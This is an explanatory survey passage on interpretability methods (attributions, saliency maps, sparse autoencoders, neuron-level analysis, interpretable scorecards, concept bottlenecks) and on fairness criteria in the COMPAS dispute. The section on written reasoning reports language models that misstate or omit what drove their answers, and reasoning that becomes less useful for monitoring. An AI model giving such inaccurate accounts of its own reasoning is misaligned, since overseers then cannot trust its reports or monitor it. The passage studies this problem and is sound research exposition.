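| Expected output, no inputs known | 10 | 10 |
| Expected output, only x₁ known | 30 | 30 |
| Expected output, only x₂ known | 30 | 10 |
| Expected output, both known | 30 | 30 |
| Credit for x₁ | 10 | 20 |
| Credit for x₂ | 10 | 0 |

Conditional values show which inputs carry information about the output, and interventional values show which inputs the model uses. A court that asks whether a lender's model used gender needs interventional values. If another input reveals gender, conditional values could attribute much of the output to gender even though the model never receives it. That would mislead the court, but it could help a regulator looking for inputs that stand in for gender.

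Interventional values also have a weakness. To calculate them, the software runs the model on applicants whose debt is 30 in one record and 10 in the other. No such applicants exist, so the training data doesn't determine the model's output for them. For example, the function (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives the same output as f for every real applicant, but its interventional values are 10 and 10.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about this problem for rankings of inputs. Suppose training can produce either a model that relies more on x₁ or an equally good one that relies more on x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it isn't stable when developers retrain. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it orders every pair of inputs. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the four-line proof. Averaging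 attributions across many retrained models makes a ranking steadier, but the average no longer describes the one model that scores applicants.

Explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had run into such disagreements in their work. They had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe.

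### Saliency maps of random networks

For image classifiers, attributions are usually saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest map shows the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether popular methods share this property. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not, even though the networks had lost everything they had learned. Guided BackProp differs from the plain gradient mainly in that it discards negative values on the way back through the network.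 Other researchers had shown that discarding these values partly reconstructs the input picture.

Integrated Gradients, another common method, adds up gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two pictures. When the researchers tested it on a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the map after they had randomized many layers, but the map's positive and negative values soon had no correlation with the original ones. The outline remained because the multiplication gives every black pixel a value of zero, whatever the weights are.

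In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks fit more than 95 percent of the training set. On handwritten digits, the Guided BackProp map for such a network still marked most of the digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, also produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A doctor who judged a map by whether it outlined the tumour could therefore approve one that had nothing to do with the model's diagnosis.

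*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the data. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided BackProp both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. So a failed test counts against a method only on the kind of task tested. Passing is also weak evidence, since it shows that a map depends on the weights but not that it describes their effect correctly.

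### When attributions are no better than guessing

A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have helped. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions. The class consists of methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

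The reason is easy to see for a model with one input. Suppose the predicted risk is 20 percent at an income of $50,000 and averages 15 percent over the baseline. Completeness then fixes the attribution for income at 5 points. The risk could be falling at $50,000, so that a slightly higher income would help, or it could be rising. The attribution is the same in both cases if the curve's values elsewhere keep the average at 15 percent. For models with many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues show that they can give an input any attribution by changing the model only outside the range that the question concerns.

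The theorem covers every rule for guessing from an attribution which of two behaviours a model has. If a rule recognises every model with a falling risk at least 80 percent of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise models with a rising risk more than 20 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "falling" 80 percent of the time would do as well.

The proof needs two assumptions:

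- The input can vary continuously around the case in question, and some baseline cases lie outside the range of interest.
- The models under consideration include functions made of straight pieces that bend freely outside that range. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions are correct.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions could work better on the models that training produces. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. They varied single inputs by up to 10 percent of their range, measured how the output changed, and then tried to predict the change from attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to the level of guessing, both on whether to raise or lower an input and on whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes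 did better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

The theorem doesn't rule out simpler approaches. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and for larger ones a lender can run the model again. In the case that Pratama and Tseng documented, the post-hoc methods ranked the $92,000 loan as the largest influence. That doesn't establish that asking for $60,000 would have lowered the risk, but running the model with that amount would show whether it did. Reruns require a specific question, however, because trying 20 values of one input takes 20 runs, while trying every combination of 20 values for ten inputs takes about 10 trillion.

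Users often draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' measured survival. But the value can be near zero even when the effect is large.

### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Attributions link inputs to outputs without describing what happens in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the network's computation, and Anthropic (2025) divided this work into two steps. Researchers first look for features, the building blocks of the computation that people can interpret. They then trace circuits, the processes by which features interact to produce an output.

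Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because it could have failed. But analyzing a prompt of only a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

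Anthropic (2023) rejected single neurons, the seemingly natural candidates for features, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can carry three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network measures how far the combined signal extends in that feature's direction, and a ReLU sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. If the other two are active together, each with strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. This works well only if features are rarely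 active at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It turns a layer's signals x into a much longer list a, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the signals from that list:

a = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Da

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained such networks with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found many that people could interpret. The reconstruction isn't exact, so part of the layer's computation remains unexplained.

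This approach relies on four assumptions. No general theory yet shows when training produces networks that satisfy them.

| Assumption | Meaning | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | A concept is a direction, and its strength is the distance along it | Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures |
| Sparsity | Only a few features are active at once | Overlapping features distort one another |
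| Locality | A small part of the network produces each behaviour | Other parts take over when researchers switch that part off |
| Compositionality | Descriptions of the parts combine into a description of the whole | Each description is nearly right, but together they predict the wrong output |

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network has two neurons and two concepts, with strengths p and q. If one neuron computes p + q and the other p − q, both respond to both concepts, but the network isn't representing more concepts than it has neurons.

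### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control one behaviour.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further. He had helped establish the older view, and in 2023 a project he started at OpenAI had found at most 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable. He now estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

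Cammarata blames the earlier results on weak tools and flawed architectures. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. He also thinks many apparently unrelated responses develop from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself".

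The 90 percent is a preliminary estimate that depends on how many weak responses the auditor counts and what the auditor accepts as one job. Critics also doubt that it matters much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that more than 99.99 percent of what happens inside leading models remains unexplained. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay.

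In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more careful measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. When they switched off the 92.2 percent of expert neurons with the weakest signals for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which made the test fairly easy. Replacing a neuron's strong signals with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching it off.

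In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John, so its effect is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's estimate, because a neuron could still have different effects on different occasions.

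These findings make the first step of mechanistic interpretability easier, because researchers can study the network itself without first training a second network that only approximates it. Neurons are already useful in some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

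The second step remains hard because so many neurons take part. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by 2.9 percent. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A loan officer could not follow a scorecard with that many entries, even if each were clearly labelled. The study also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested needs 12 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent, when the count includes a part they had left untouched.

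### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is also an output of the network and can leave out or misstate what determined the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a model that added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

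In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

Newer models may be harder to check in this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model doesn't need the written steps to reach its answer, the steps can be wrong even when the answer is right. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of decomposing whole networks and now prioritises methods that detect unwanted behaviour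 from a model's internal signals.

### What a theory of features would have to supply

A theory would first have to define a feature, so that two researchers who study the same network find the same ones. In a purely linear network, this is impossible without further conditions. If one layer multiplies by A and the next by B, we can replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, and the network still computes the same function BA, although the signals between the layers can be very different. A ReLU between the layers removes most of this freedom, because mixing neurons then usually changes the function. This is a reason to treat neurons, rather than arbitrary directions, as natural units, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron corresponds to a human concept.

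Circuits need a definition as well. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the main source of confusion is how to decide where one circuit ends and another begins, which had looked like a detail. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can support interpretability by explaining how such structures arise in training.

The theory would also have to predict how errors in the descriptions of single neurons add up. If the errors of 286,000 neurons are independent and equally large, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 535 times a single error. If they all point the same way, the total is 286,000 times a single error. Without knowing which case is closer to the truth, researchers can't conclude from good descriptions of single neurons that they understand the whole network.

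### How to show that an explanation is wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to brain imaging before 2009. That year, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had deliberately used a standard analysis that tested many spots in the brain without correcting for chance. A search through 34 million features can also produce chance matches. If each feature has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given pattern by accident, about 34 will match it.

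Attributions, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene in a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives, including the possibility that the method would find the same thing in an untrained network.

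An explanation can fail such a test only if it predicts something definite. "The model ignores age" is wrong if changing an applicant's age changes any score, whereas "age was one of several factors" is compatible with almost any result. If a lender draws 3,000 applications at random, changes the age on each and finds every score unchanged, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the same change would alter fewer than 0.1 percent of scores among similar applicants. For a small enough network, a verifier could replace this estimate with a proof covering every age within a stated range.

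## Models built to be understood

A lender that uses a short scorecard doesn't need a separate method to explain a rejection, because the points show how the score was calculated. Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models like this for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain complicated ones afterwards. Her 2019 paper became the best-known case for interpretable models.

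### Rudin's argument

Rudin starts from the premise that a post-hoc explanation can't match a model everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 percent, and nobody can tell which applicants those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misrepresent how the model reached them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. If both are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions and wrongly suggest that the model used race.

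This premise is a strong objection to explanations that stand in for a whole model, but a weaker one to narrow claims. A statement such as "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin replies that such a statement doesn't help a loan officer who knows something that isn't in the data and must decide how much to adjust the score.

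She also argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones on tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age, income and past defaults. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed data set differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered an interpretable model that performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

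These examples come from Rudin's own work, but there is independent support. In 2024 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard methods on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The premise doesn't carry over easily to photographs or text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself.

Rudin adds that complexity also leads to data-entry errors. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, 73 percent of the forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent for a model with three entries.

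She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and suggests that the law could require this for some decisions. A weaker rule would make companies report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Companies can't easily charge for predictions that anyone could work out by hand, and she sees policy as the only way around this commercial obstacle.

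### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin argues that simple models succeed because the data often permit a large set of equally good models. The larger this set, the more likely it is to contain a simple one.

For example, a rule list with three if-then rules and a default answer can take about 15.5 million forms if there are 100 conditions to choose from. Suppose that one in a million of all the models under consideration is nearly as accurate as the best, and that rule lists are a random sample of all these models. Then about 16 rule lists would be nearly as accurate as the best model. If only one model in a billion were that accurate, the chance of finding even one such rule list would be below 2 percent.

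Rule lists aren't a random sample, so the argument needs a better foundation. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr supplied one in 2022. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within distance r, where distance measures how differently two models predict. If everything within distance r of a good model is also good, then its simple neighbour is good too. The set of good models is hard to measure directly, but the researchers found that similar accuracy from very different learning methods on the same data is a useful sign that the set is large.

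In 2023 Semenova and colleagues linked noise in the data to the size of the set of models that perform well. Noisy data lead developers to choose simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these perform well. This helps to explain why simple models work in lending and criminal justice, where outcomes depend heavily on later events, such as losing a job, that no application form could contain. There is less reason to expect simple models to work for recognising objects in photographs, where the picture nearly always contains enough information to identify the object.

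### Rule lists and point scores

Even if a good simple model exists, developers still have to find it. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point. On data from Florida, the program found this model for predicting arrest within two years:

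1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

CORELS can rule out many lists without trying them. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 percent of cases, for a total of 0.36. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35 percent of all cases, its total will be at least 0.37 whatever rules follow. The program can discard every list that starts with those two rules, including more than 900,000 ways of adding three more from the 98 remaining conditions. Once it has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that none does better on the training data than the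 best one it found. This took less than a minute for the Florida data, though the problem is computationally hard in general.

The simplest generalization bound is useless for large networks but informative for rule lists. If a list is chosen from 15.5 million candidates, fixed in advance, using 7,000 training cases, the bound on its error is only 3.7 percentage points above its training error, at 95 percent confidence.

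Point scores work similarly. RiskSLIM, another program from Rudin's group, searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 and penalizes each item it includes. In one of its models for rearrest, being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and having two or more prior arrests adds one. A total of 0 means a risk of 27 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73 percent. A judge can calculate the score by hand and see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge.

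### Sums of curves

A generalized additive model allows more detail. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve estimated from the data. One way to fit the curves is to adjust each in turn to whatever the others leave unexplained, and repeat until the curves stop changing.

Suppose b is −2.0, and an applicant wants to borrow as much as they earn in a year, which adds 1.5. Their income subtracts 0.4, and two late payments add 0.9. The total is 0, which means a 50 percent risk of default. If the curve for loan size falls to 0.6 at 65 percent of yearly income, borrowing that amount instead would lower the total to −0.9 and the risk to 29 percent. Anyone with the curves can work this out, whereas an attribution doesn't show how the output would change.

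The curves can also reveal a problem that accuracy scores don't show. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model to the records of pneumonia patients and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Doctors could see the asthma term in the model and change it.

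A plain additive model can't represent an effect that depends on two inputs together, such as when debt matters more at low incomes. Developers can add surfaces for selected pairs of inputs, but each one makes the model harder to read. Duplicated inputs cause trouble for additive models, as they do for attributions, because the model can divide an effect between their curves in any way without changing its predictions.

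### Concept bottlenecks

Developers can build image networks that base their answers on concepts people recognise. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the input, then calculates its answer from that list alone. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. It was about as accurate as a standard network, and a doctor who disagreed about a bone spur could correct that entry and get a new grade. However, someone has to label the concepts in the training data.

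The concepts can also leak, meaning that they carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose a loan model has a concept called "stable job" with a strength between 0 and 1. If the developers train both steps together, the network could learn to give 0.99 to applicants with stable jobs in one district and 0.91 to those in another. A reader would take both values to mean "stable". But if the second step multiplies the concept by 20, the difference of 0.08 changes the log-odds of default by 1.6, and so changes the odds by a factor of about five. The prediction then depends on the district, although no concept is named for it.

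Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 closes this channel, though a long list of concepts could still encode hidden information together. Rounding can also lower accuracy, because the leaked information was often useful.

Rudin favours another design for pictures, a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But they measure resemblance using internal signals, so two parts that they score as similar may look different to people.

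### Transformers with few connections

Language models have no short list of inputs to turn into rules or curves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to simplify the whole network. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

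The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on that circuit.

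In the clearest case, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

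Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers predicted that the model would misjudge the nesting depth in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the leading models. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, but they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also chose the three circuits they studied closely because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day of work.

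Sparse models may offer an indirect way to study dense ones. In early experiments, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between their internal signals. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed what the dense model wrote. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the weights that remain in a sparse model make sense individually, unlike those in dense models.

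### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs tried a less drastic constraint on a much larger model. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), it announced a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. A technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

Steerling has a concept module just before its output. The module splits the network's final signal into more than 33,000 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones that the model learns on its own, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is the sum of the contributions from all these parts. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concept "Risk and Danger" contributed most to part of the answer.

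An automated system labelled the training text with these concepts. In a small test covering 34 concepts, people rated how well the system's names fitted lists of typical words. The names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for decoys.

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Scores are percentages.

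| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

These models also differ in their data and design, so the table can't show how much the concept module lowers performance. To measure this, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that it lowers performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. But training Steerling took about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of those runs, and all the models in the table are far behind the leading models of 2026.

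It is also uncertain how much the named concepts explain. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6 percent of the contributions to the output, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. The contributions add up exactly, but they would for any choice of concepts, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for. An informal forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions.

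Experiments in which researchers strengthen a concept and check the resulting text address this worry more directly. On a scale from 0 to 2, the target concept scored 0.03 in ordinary text and 1.07 when strengthened, so the concepts do affect the output. But the text became less fluent, and for about a third of the concepts, no amount of strengthening worked. Further training raised the average to 1.25. Before that training, naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and produced much more fluent text.

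Guide Labs doesn't claim that the whole network is understandable. The layers that compute how strongly each concept applies are as opaque as those in any other transformer. Steerling can therefore show that "Risk and Danger" influenced an answer, but not how the network detected that the question was about risk.

### Do people understand simple models?

People may misjudge even a model they can read in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two inputs or eight. Some participants could see its weights, while others saw only its prediction. The experiments involved 3,800 people.

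People who saw a formula with two inputs were best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when they were good. People who could see the model's weights were also worse at noticing large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

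This result suggests that seeing a model's formula may not make the people who use it daily more careful. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's proposal, since much of the benefit she describes comes from specialists who examine a model before anyone relies on it, as with the asthma term. Still, a lender that expects its loan officers to catch a model's errors should test whether they do.

### The argument from medicine

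In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine shouldn't insist on interpretable models, because doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Careful trials justified such treatments without a known mechanism.

London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. An interpretable model could similarly mislead doctors who mistake its associations for causes. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will get wrong diagnoses that the more accurate model would have avoided.

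London wants regulators to limit each model to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. Because he doesn't think a good test score is enough, he also wants hospitals to compare the model with standard care in prospective trials and keep checking it in use. On this view, the pneumonia model accurately predicted who dies under current care and was unsuitable only for deciding who needs care, so the remedy is to use data that fit the decision. But Caruana and colleagues noticed the mismatch because they could read the model.

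Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to. London's argument applies when an opaque model is more accurate, while Rudin's proposed rule applies when an interpretable one is equally good. London gives no reason to prefer an opaque model for a loan or rearrest score built from a table of facts. For medical images, the opaque model may be more accurate, and then the choice depends on how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using an interpretable one.

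Defenders of interpretable medical AI reply that the combined accuracy of doctor and model is what matters. Suppose an opaque model is right 90 percent of the time and doctors can't tell when it is wrong. An interpretable model that is right 88 percent of the time would bring the final accuracy to 92 percent if doctors caught a third of its errors without overruling correct answers. The apartment experiments show that hospitals would have to measure how often doctors catch errors instead of assuming it. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act without a doctor, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

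The comparison with drugs is also weak because a model's inputs change with the equipment and the patients, whereas aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of machine. Such a network can pass a trial in the hospitals that supplied its training data and fail in one that labels its images differently. The tests in varied settings that London demands would catch this error only if they included such a hospital, while a radiologist who could see that the model was using the word would spot the problem immediately.

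## Fairness: what cannot be had together and what developers can choose

People who can read every line of a model may still disagree about whether it is fair, because fairness has several precise meanings and one model usually can't satisfy them all. Let A be a person's group and Y the outcome, which is 1 if a borrower defaults or a defendant is rearrested, and 0 otherwise. S is the risk that the model predicts, and Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the person as high-risk. These are the most common criteria:

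- Equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.
- Equal error rates: the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the same for every group, and so is the false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a).
- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a.

Predictive parity is similar to calibration but simpler, and it applies to flags instead of scores. It requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, to be the same in every group.

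### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the US nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting rearrest, was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It counts a medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
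|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared error rates and found that Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, since a flag meant about the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Anthony Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS was also calibrated, and concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the journalists had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of flagged people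 in both groups were rearrested, but answered that Black defendants were wrongly flagged much more often. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which measure should be used to judge the score's fairness.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's criterion made ProPublica's finding unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are rearrested, and FNR its false negative rate. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

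FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50 percent, it correctly flags 325 people and wrongly flags 217 of the 500 who are not rearrested, or 43 percent. In the group with a base rate of 40 percent, it correctly flags 260 and wrongly flags 173 of the 600 who are not rearrested, or 29 percent. No change to the model can remove this gap without making the PPV or the false negative rate unequal.

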